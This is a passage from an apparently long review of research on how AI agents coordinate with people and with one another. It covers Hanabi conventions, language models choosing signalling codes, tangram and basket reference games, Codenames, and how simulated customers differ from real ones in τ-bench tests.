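A larger gap does not mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points, but 15% of them failed. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card that could fail, so their gaps were zero and they made almost no mistakes. Because the gap can't exceed the predicted failure rate, a cautious player will always have a small one. The scores also show a different pattern from the gaps. With the usual penalty for losing all lives, people playing with scripted partners had an average score of 7.2, while the rule-based agents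 averaged 10.7.

### A larger gap at every level

OBL offers a useful comparison, because each level has more freedom to read meaning into hints. Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each of the five levels that Hu and colleagues had released:

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
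| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level OBL agents make plays that look riskier on a literal reading, yet fewer of them fail than at level 1. So large gaps are not unique to people. One would expect the gap to grow with each level if the measure tracks how much partners read into each other's choices, although the theory behind OBL does not predict that it must.

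That reading can be wrong when the partners come from different levels. In an October 2026 follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from all five levels. A level-5 agent and a level-1 agent averaged 19.3 points together, less than the 21.1 that two level-1 agents scored. When its level-1 partner named a card's colour, the level-5 agent often played the card at once, and 13% of these plays failed, compared with about 1% when its partner was also level 5. The level-5 agent treated the hint as a signal to play, but level-1 agents don't use colour hints that way. Agents from levels 2 to 5 worked well together.

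### What people do that the agents do not

Fukushima and Puphal also broke the gap down by situation, to see whether people and agents use the same conventions. The most important convention they share is playing a card immediately after the partner names its colour. At level 5, these plays have a literal failure probability of 41%, but fewer than 1% fail, and they account for three quarters of the agent's total gap. The gap in this situation is almost the same for people (+40.9 points) as for the agent (+40.3).

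The researchers compared people with each level in 21 situations. In 11 of them, people had a larger gap than any agent, and the researchers set these aside. In the other ten, which they treat as shared conventions, people differed from level 1 by 15.9 points on average but from level 2 by only 4.1. Level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2 was. The resemblance to level 2 therefore applies to only about half of the situations.

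This does not mean that people reason exactly two steps ahead. In several of the shared situations, the agents' gap hardly grows after level 2 or 3, so the higher levels look much alike. Players may also be following rules that their community worked out over many years instead of reasoning through the steps.

The largest difference involves hints that point to one card but mean that the player should play another, which Hanabi players call a *finesse*. Suppose the partner points to a 3 when no 3 can be played yet. Reading the hint as "play this card" would make no sense, so a player who knows the convention plays a different card from an agreed position in the hand, expecting it to be the missing 2.

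When people played a card immediately after a colour hint to a different card, the gap was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 for level 5. After a number hint to a different card, the gap was +41.1 for people and +10.3 for level 5. In the clearest cases, where a colour hint pointed elsewhere and no hint had ever touched the card they played, people failed 5.7% of the time, against a literal prediction of 69.6%. These situations are uncommon, making up about 4% of people's plays and less than 0.5% of level 5's.

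The training method may explain why. A level-1 agent interprets a hint as if a random player had given it, so a hint about one card gives it almost no information about the others. Each later level builds on the one before, and none of the five learned to use this kind of hint. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a system built this way may be unable to express such hints.

The pattern also appeared in a second set of 1,752 games, which shared no records with the first. The gaps in the two sets correlated at 0.97 across situations. But both sets came from hanab.live, so this result confirms the pattern only for that community. Players there hardly need to know each other to play this way. Pairs who appeared together only once in the data, and rarely with anyone else, already had a gap of +22.1 points.

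People also relied on conventions earlier in the game than level 5 did. In the first five turns, people's gap was +18.3 points and level 5's was +6.8. Both gaps peaked in the middle of the game, at +39.2 for people and +36.7 for level 5.

### Blocking a convention

A large gap in some situation doesn't show how much the players depend on it. To find out, Fukushima and Puphal blocked OBL agents from making certain kinds of plays and used each agent's next choice instead. They compared 1,000 games with and without the block, using the same decks.

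The researchers first stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, and the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents could still interpret the hint, though, and often played the same card a turn later. The researchers then blocked these later plays too, by forbidding agents to play any card when they knew only its colour. The score fell by 5.8 points and the gap shrank to +3.5.

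They then blocked narrower kinds of play. The kind that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of all plays, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points. Most of that drop was unrelated to the convention, because blocking random plays equally often lowered the score by 0.27. The remaining 0.12 points could be due to chance.

Blocking the top eight kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. When one signal is unavailable, the agents can use another or wait a turn, but they have fewer ways to convey the same information when many are blocked. A situation can therefore contribute a lot to the gap and still be easy to replace.

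These figures may overstate the block's long-term harm, since agents trained under it might find other solutions. The researchers could not test the finesse this way because the agents hardly ever used it.

### Building a stand-in for a Hanabi player

Testing many agents with human partners takes many games, so the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, uses human proxies instead. Entrants register their agent in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which are not public, so they cannot keep adjusting the agent to suit these particular partners.

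The researchers built two proxies for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. They first trained networks to predict each player's next action in recorded games from hanab.live. These imitators were brittle. When each two-player imitator played with a copy of itself, one scored 0 in 11% of games and the other in 18%. The researchers therefore trained the imitators further through self-play and penalized them for departing from their original choices, similar to how the driving agents were tied to human data. Afterwards, the two-player proxies scored 0 in at most 0.1% of games.

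Several checks suggest that the proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of human actions in games they had not seen, compared with 66% and 71% for the original imitators. They gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. The researchers went through one game move by move and found that 88% of the moves followed the community's conventions.

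The penalty was essential. In a separate test, an agent trained without it still scored well with copies of itself, but it predicted only 33% of human actions and coordinated poorly with the imitator it had started from.

The level-4 OBL agent mentioned earlier, which used no human data, leads the published two-player results with a score of 21.04. Fictitious Co-Play, which had done well with people in Overcooked, scored 14.01. Other-play averaged 13.91 but had a median of 19, so its games either went fairly well or went very badly. The plain imitator had the lowest score, although it predicted human actions better than any other entry.

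DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no training on Hanabi, scored an average of 5.43 in the two-player game, and 9.91 when the prompt explained the community's conventions. In the three-player game, where no OBL agent was available, it had the highest average, 14.62. Each average comes from only 100 games, and the model is now old.

Fukushima and Puphal tested whether imitation preserves the conventions that distinguish people from agents. They trained one clone on 1,700 human games from the challenge's public data and another on games by level-5 agents. Because the human clone always scored 0 with a copy of itself, they paired it with a level-5 agent:

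| Situation | People's gap with people | Human clone's gap with a level-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Played after a colour hint to a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Played after a number hint to a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint pointing to it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone kept the most common convention. When it played its newest card immediately after learning the card's colour, its gap was +59.9 points, slightly larger than level 5's. The conventions it lost rarely appear in the records. The clone of level-5 agents was much closer to its source, and it improved further with more games.

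The partner may explain part of this loss. Level-5 agents rarely use the finesse, so a hint from one of them probably doesn't mean "play the other card", and a person who read it that way might fail too. The researchers point out that the clone of level-5 agents did not fail in the same way with unhinted cards, but that clone had not learned from people who finesse. Pairing the human clone with people who use the convention would be a fairer test.

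Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and had further training. The proxies' average similarity to people is little evidence of how they handle the finesse, because only about 2% of plays in the public data follow a hint to a different card. The game that Dizdarević and colleagues analysed move by move included ordinary signals to play or save a card, but no finesse. If the proxies miss finesses, an agent that also misses them could score well with the proxies and still confuse a regular player on hanab.live.

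Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between their proxies and people to future work. Even a perfect proxy would represent only players who have learned this community's conventions. Someone who learned Hanabi at home may never have heard of a finesse, and would probably assume that a hint about one card refers only to that card.

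## Language models agreeing on signals with an unfamiliar partner

A newcomer to Hanabi knows what a hint literally means. A language model has also learned from human writing which words go together and which choices people find natural, so two models that have never played together might choose the same code without practice. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games and found that different models often choose different codes.

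### A light that means cat or dog

One of the nine is Cat and Dog, the game Hu and colleagues used to explain Off-Belief Learning. Alice can signal the animal to Bob without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides it from him, or end the game and score 1 point. A correct guess from Bob scores 10, a wrong guess scores −10, and declining to guess scores 0.5.

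If Bob reads the light correctly with probability $q$, his guess is worth

$$10q-10(1-q)=20q-10.$$

Strangers have no agreed code, so $q$ is 0.5 and the guess is worth nothing on average:

| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Average score for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the wall | Name the animal he sees | 5 |
| End the game | None | 1 |
| Signal with the light | Decline to guess | 0.5 |
| Signal with the light | Guess | 0 |

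Signalling beats removing the wall only if $20q-10$ is more than 5, so Alice would have to be over 75% sure that Bob uses the same code.

Hayler and colleagues gave language models a written description of each game and told them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. They used the models in two ways. A *text agent* plays one role and chooses each move on its turn. A *code agent* writes a program in advance that can play both roles. The other games pose related problems, such as who should go first through a narrow tunnel. The researchers based the tunnel game on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

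Five models wrote six programs each for Cat and Dog. These are the average scores when both roles came from one program, from two programs by the same model, and from programs by different models:

| Model | One program | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
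| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Gemini's programs always agreed with one another, and GPT-5.2's almost always did, but this did not help them agree with other models' programs. Claude's programs mostly disagreed even among themselves, though the middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model. Programs that removed the wall would have scored 5 in every column.

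Many of the programs based their code on order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet and people usually say "on" before "off", so some programs turned the light on for a cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which puts "off" first and gives the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Text agents had the same trouble. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then chose "on" for a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural convention was the reverse, with the light on to warn of a dog. Its reasoning did not mention that Bob could decline to guess.

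The researchers also asked each text agent for the same move 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models, when playing Alice, turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy for playing with a stranger. They removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when the light was their only clue.

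### New words and an identical partner

If a model worked out its strategy from the payoffs, the wording of the game should not matter. Hayler and colleagues replaced the choice between on and off with one between a red and a blue light, and separately translated the whole description into German. With the coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also more often ended the game for 1 point, and the German version strengthened this tendency.

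Another version told each model that its partner was an identical copy. Signalling could then be worth the risk, because a copy might find the same code natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. But it turned on the light for both animals, so even a perfect copy could not have told the animals apart. Qwen3-14B and OLMo, which had almost always removed the wall, did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. The models acted as if they shared a code with their copies, but most had no consistent code.

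More reasoning did not reliably solve the problem either. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Its longer reasoning was more likely to invent a shared convention. Three newer models improved with effort, by very different amounts. This is how often they removed the wall as Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
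|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The rest of the time they signalled. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. Gemini changed in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it must have removed the wall every time. These results give little basis for predicting what the stronger models released since then would do.

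Hayler and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures. A model may reason badly about how its partner will read the light, or it may not notice that no convention exists. They acknowledge that the game can't distinguish between these causes.

### When labels help

Labels can also help unfamiliar partners agree on signals. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player sees card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. The second player sees this choice and responds. Choosing B guarantees 8 points if the second player responds sensibly. Using A for one card and C for the other can earn 10, provided both players know which letter stands for which card. Pairs of programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points because nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2. Earlier methods for zero-shot coordination ignore the labels and score 8.

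In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code earns the maximum score. Programs by different models averaged 6.48 because some chose the code with the best payoff and others still followed alphabetical order. Similarly, when one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow on it, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

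Text agents did best in Hint-Guess, a game that rewards reading hints the way people usually do. Each player has a hand of cards, and one shows a card to tell the other which card to pick from their own hand. For example, the guesser might hold a red 1 and a blue 2 and know that the other player has a blue 3 and a green 4. The blue 3 would point to the blue 2, so if the other player shows the green 4, they probably mean the red 1. This resembles the finesse in Hanabi, where a hint about one card is a signal to play another. With the hardest kind of hand, in 94% of games four models gave the hint a person would be expected to give, though their partners were other models. The programs that code agents wrote for this game did poorly.

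### Principles agreed in advance

Designers who want their agents to cooperate with strangers could agree on a learning algorithm, as in strict zero-shot coordination. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers instead agree on a few sentences of advice, called a *coordination-friendly definition*, and each add them to their model's prompt. The hand-written version is an instruction to check whether a different signal would work equally well, or whether the two players could swap roles. If either is true, the model should avoid the plan because it depends on an arbitrary choice.

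In Cat and Dog, the researchers paired four models in all 16 combinations, including each with itself, and ran five games per combination. The average score was 3.3 without advice and 4.3 with examples of good coordination from three other games, though some pairs given examples still made serious mistakes. With the written principles, every game scored 5. For programs written by different models, the average rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

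Removing the wall also works with a partner who has never read the principles, because anyone can name an animal they can see. In other games, the safe choice may work only if the partner makes it too.

The principles hurt performance in a game where players had time to build a code. Ad-Hoc Conventions is like Cat and Dog but lasts ten rounds, with two levers in place of the animals and two shapes in place of the light. Revealing the right lever every round scores 50 in total. Suppose instead that Alice sends a shape in the first round and Bob guesses. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, but either way both players now know what the shape should mean. If they stick to that meaning, they earn 90 in the other nine rounds. Their total is 100 or 80, an average of 90, so strangers should take the risk.

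| Agents | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, text agents playing together | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2, text agents playing together | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Programs by different models | 25.5 | 36.2 |

With the principles, the text agents revealed the lever in every round and never formed a code. The programs gained a little, but only because they had done so badly before. A program that starts with its own code and never revises it loses 10 points a round with a partner that uses the opposite code.

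In another game, two players cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, with a penalty of 1,000 points. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score improved from −150 to −16, which means the bridge never collapsed in those 50 games. But its failure rate, which also counts very slow crossings, rose from 14% to 30%, because both players sometimes waited for the other to go first. The principles discourage arbitrary decisions such as choosing who goes first.

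Hayler and colleagues also had a language model propose and revise principles, keeping those that raised scores in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The resulting set is about a third as long as the hand-written version and recommends actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. Grok 4.1 Fast's text agents did better with it across the games than with the hand-written advice, but neither version helped text agents in a small form of Hanabi. The researchers consider too much caution better than relying on brittle codes, but they leave open how to avoid both.

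### Shorthand between partners

People often form a code by talking to each other. In a *repeated reference game*, one person describes one of several odd shapes and the other has to find it. The shapes are often *tangrams*, which are made from simple geometric pieces and have no standard names. The first description of a shape may be long, but after a few rounds the pair might simply call it "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this temporary agreement a *conceptual pact*. It is a convention in the same sense as those for levers and lights, because another pair might have settled on a different name.

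*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. Both players saw a board of 20 pieces, and one of them knew which was the target. The players swapped roles after each correct choice. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and people in 99.8%. Late in a session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. The agents' turns averaged about 59 words, compared with 7 for people.

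Partners may reuse each other's words without having formed a pact, since any two people describing a crown are likely to say "crown". To control for this, the researchers combined one speaker's part from one pair with the other speaker's part from another pair. The two parts came from similar points in their sessions and described the same target. Both speakers had practice describing it, but not with each other.

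About one turn in five contained shared wording in real human pairs, but few did in the re-paired conversations. Among the agents, 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in re-paired ones contained shared wording. The agents used matching words because they came from the same model, whether or not they had talked to each other.

However, this measure could hardly have detected a pact between agents. A 59-word turn almost certainly contains at least one shared expression, so the score was already near its maximum and shared history had little room to raise it. When Wang and colleagues instead counted how much wording the agents shared, real pairs shared slightly more in the middle of the session.

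The difference in shortening is firmer evidence, though the comparison favours people because they played more rounds. An agent session ended if the describer leaked the target's label, so agents averaged 20 rounds and people 78. Human pairs referred to each piece almost four times on average, and agent pairs less than twice. But people already used fewer words the second time they described a piece, while the agents' descriptions barely got shorter. The agents were not asked to be brief or penalised for long messages. The study did not pair people with agents, so it can't show whether a human partner would have led the agents to shorten their descriptions.

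### People paired with models

Two other studies from 2026 did pair them. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, last ten rounds |
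|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies started no better than the mixed pairs but were almost perfect by the fourth set of ten. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with itself would have expected it to do very well with people. People mostly described the figures using comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while only 5% of descriptions in the model pairs relied on comparisons alone. The rest described geometry, wholly or in part.

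In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as those between two people, and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs were still clearly less accurate than human pairs. Pairs of copies of the model with the same instructions were both brief and accurate, so length was not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names for them. With the new instructions, 59% of the model's human partners thought it was a person, compared with 12% for the original version.

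*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of baskets, which are harder to nickname. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to arrange them in the same order from a larger set. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2 in the two roles, and each pair played four rounds. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest and did not improve, despite much longer conversations.

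Part of the fall occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which is unrelated to pacts. Performance also fell, from 92% to 77%, when two copies of GPT-5.2 were paired, which seems to contradict the near-perfect performance of pairs in the tangram study.

In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), including researchers from both projects, ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. This time each model could still see the pictures from earlier rounds. Accuracy was high throughout, so the earlier decline may have happened partly because the models could no longer see those pictures. The researchers told half the pairs to be informative but concise, and these pairs kept writing long descriptions. They explicitly told the other half to shorten their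 descriptions over the rounds, and these pairs used 63% fewer words with GPT-5.2 and 76% fewer with GPT-5.5. By the last round, the GPT-5.5 pairs in this second group used fewer than three words per basket and still got 97.5% right.

These models could use a shorthand but did not adopt one until told to. The two prompts differed in format and other details, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole effect. No people took part, and two copies of a model may accept each other's labels more easily than a person would. A label like "dark round basket" can be too vague when several baskets fit it.

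Training may work better than instructions. Jones and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Vaduguru and others that rewarded models for being understood and penalized them for long messages. The models then formed conventions with human listeners, even though the people could only listen. Without such a penalty, a model loses nothing by writing long descriptions, but a person has to read them all. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and a model solved puzzles together, and their small shared vocabulary shrank over the trials.

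### Codenames and a teammate's associations

In the board game Codenames, partners can't agree on names by discussing them. The board shows 25 words, and only the clue-giver knows which belong to their team. The clue-giver says one word and a number, such as "ocean, 2", and the guesser looks for two words that fit. If the guesser picks one particular word, the assassin, their team loses immediately. A clue works only if the guesser makes the same associations as the clue-giver. Archibald and Brosnahan (2024), in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, compare Codenames to a game in which two players score only by choosing the same action.

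Early Codenames programs measured how closely words were associated using *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Different embeddings place words differently. In a version with only one team, pairs of programs with identical embeddings won almost every game, while pairs with different embeddings won between 59% and 98%. Most of these programs also ignored earlier turns, so a clue-giver could repeat a clue that had just failed.

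Archibald and Brosnahan built an agent that could switch among seven such programs. After each turn, it rated the result and chose the next program with a method called *upper confidence bound*. In its standard form, the method picks the program $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the program's average rating with this teammate so far, $n_i$ is how often the agent has used it, $t$ is the total number of turns, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours programs the agent has rarely used. After 20 turns, with $c$ equal to 1, it adds 1.22 for a program used twice but only 0.45 for one used 15 times. The agent therefore tries every program early on and then settles on those that work well.

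When one of the agent's seven programs used the same embedding as the teammate, the agent won 99% of games on average and made about two thirds of its eventual improvement within two games. Without an exact match, it won 88% as clue-giver, compared with 82% for choosing a program at random each turn and 85% for always using the program that did best on average across all teammates. As guesser, it won 87%, no more than the best single program, but picking that program requires knowing the possible teammates in advance. The researchers thought the agent adapted fast enough for human teammates but did not test it with people, whose associations might not resemble any of the seven embeddings.

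Large language models have a broader knowledge of words than earlier Codenames programs. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2025) found that agents built on models such as GPT-4o worked with a wider range of teammates than those programs did, although the teammates were also artificial. *Strategy and structure in Codenames* compared people with GPT-4 and found that both judged how closely pairs of words were related but organised the underlying concepts differently. A clue that fits the way a model organises concepts could therefore mislead a person.

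People have played Codenames with language models, but not always in ways that test adaptation. In *Comparing Trust in Large Language Models using the game Codenames*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, van Schelven (2026) had participants play with three agents that gave similar hints but made optimistic, neutral or pessimistic comments. Because the hints were similar, van Schelven could study how the comments affected trust, but not whether an agent could learn one player's associations.

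## Simulated customers and real ones

A customer who contacts a shop has a goal that the shop's agent can't see. The agent has to work it out from the customer's messages, ask about anything missing, and make the right change in the shop's records. This is language interpretation with ordinary users, who share everyday language with the agent but may leave things out, change their minds or phrase a request badly. Developers mostly test such agents with a *simulated user*, a language model told to play the customer. According to *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), earlier simulated users were scripted partners that chose their next move from a hand-written agenda.

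### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders or flights.
2. The simulated user receives an instruction that the agent can't see. It describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead.
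3. The two exchange messages. The agent can use its tools at any point, but the simulated user sees only the messages.
4. The simulated user ends the conversation with a stop marker.
5. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent's messages contained any required information. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. She is instructed to choose whichever saves more money if she can't do both, but also to find out both amounts. The agent has to return the bottle, leave the other items alone, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. The conversation can take any course that leads to this result.

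Yao and colleagues also measured reliability. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, they estimate its chance of succeeding $k$ times out of $k$ as

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and average this over all tasks. An agent with three successes in four attempts has an average of 75% but a pass² of only 50%. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass⁸ was below 25%. The instructions and the database were the same each time, so only the wording and course of the conversation had changed.

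The researchers acknowledged that their simulated user made mistakes, such as accepting a lamp without checking its features. They argued that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents should cope with this. Two studies from 2026 put people in the simulator's place to test whether real customers behave like the simulated ones.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups covered every task. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent and then rated it. The researchers ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. Of these, 27 were general-purpose language models and four were models trained to imitate users or people. The agent was GPT-5.2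 throughout.

They summarised the comparison in the *User-Sim Index*, which averages six scores out of 100:

$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+100\,(1-\text{MAE})}{6}.$$

The first four scores compare behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how much information the customer gives and when ($D_2$), questions and expressions of doubt ($D_3$), and reactions to errors ($D_4$). Each combines several measures. The score for one measure is twice the smaller of the human and simulated values divided by their sum, as a percentage. For example, people used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48.

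ECE, the *expected calibration error*, compares the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, ignoring their direction. If the agent's success rate with the simulator is 20 points too high on half the tasks and 20 too low on the other half, the error is 20 points, or 0.20, even though the overall success rate is right. MAE is the average difference between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings.

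The best simulator scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave 92.7:

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 (best overall) | UserLM-8B (trained on user messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
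| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.0** |

Style accounts for about 40% of the best simulator's shortfall, and success rates account for only 4%. The index can therefore mislead a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed. Gemini 2.5 Flash came almost as close to people's success rates as the groups of people came to one another, yet its index was only 61.9. Newer models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

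### Polite, thorough and slow to object

GPT-4o shows the typical differences in behaviour:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

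In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person said so, refused the proposed changes, and then repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation, even though the agent had just said it didn't match the trip. Zhou and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations. Their measure of reactions to errors counts words such as "useless" or "instead" anywhere in a conversation, so it can't show how often customers objected to a particular mistake.

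The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulated customers cooperating and sharing information early, so the agent doesn't have to deal with impatience or missing information. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these habits one at a time to see which raised the agent's success rate.

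People's judgments of success also differed from the results of the automatic check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither measure is clearly better. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong order, while the check can reject a reasonable solution that its designers did not foresee. The check also counts correctly refusing a request as a full success, which a customer may not.

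### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's measured success depends on which model plays the customer and which people that model represents. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. Success on the 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 9-point spread could easily change the ranking of two agents tested with different simulators.

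The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o playing both parts, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Success with the simulated user on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design. Each participant did four of them. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
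|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49% | 13 |
| India | 46% | 19 |
| Nigeria | 44% | 18 |
| Kenya | 44% | 16 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41% | 19 |

The differences between countries could be due to chance. Among the American groups, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, they compared White speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

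A single simulated customer can't represent speakers of both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Its 50% success rate almost exactly matched the average for the first group but was over 10 percentage points too high for the second. A developer who relied on it would not have seen that the agent served the second group worse.

### Inflated everywhere, or wrong in both directions?

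Zhou and colleagues report that simulated users generally inflate success rates. Seshadri and colleagues instead report that tests with a simulated user underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, but in only 39.0% of those it had solved three times out of five with that user.

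The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 165, shop and airline | 18 from the shop, spread evenly by difficulty |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o |
| Basis for difficulty | Average success with all the simulators | Five runs with GPT-4o |
| Success with Americans | 63.6% | 45.2% |
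| Success with simulators | Mostly higher, up to 77.8% | 50% |

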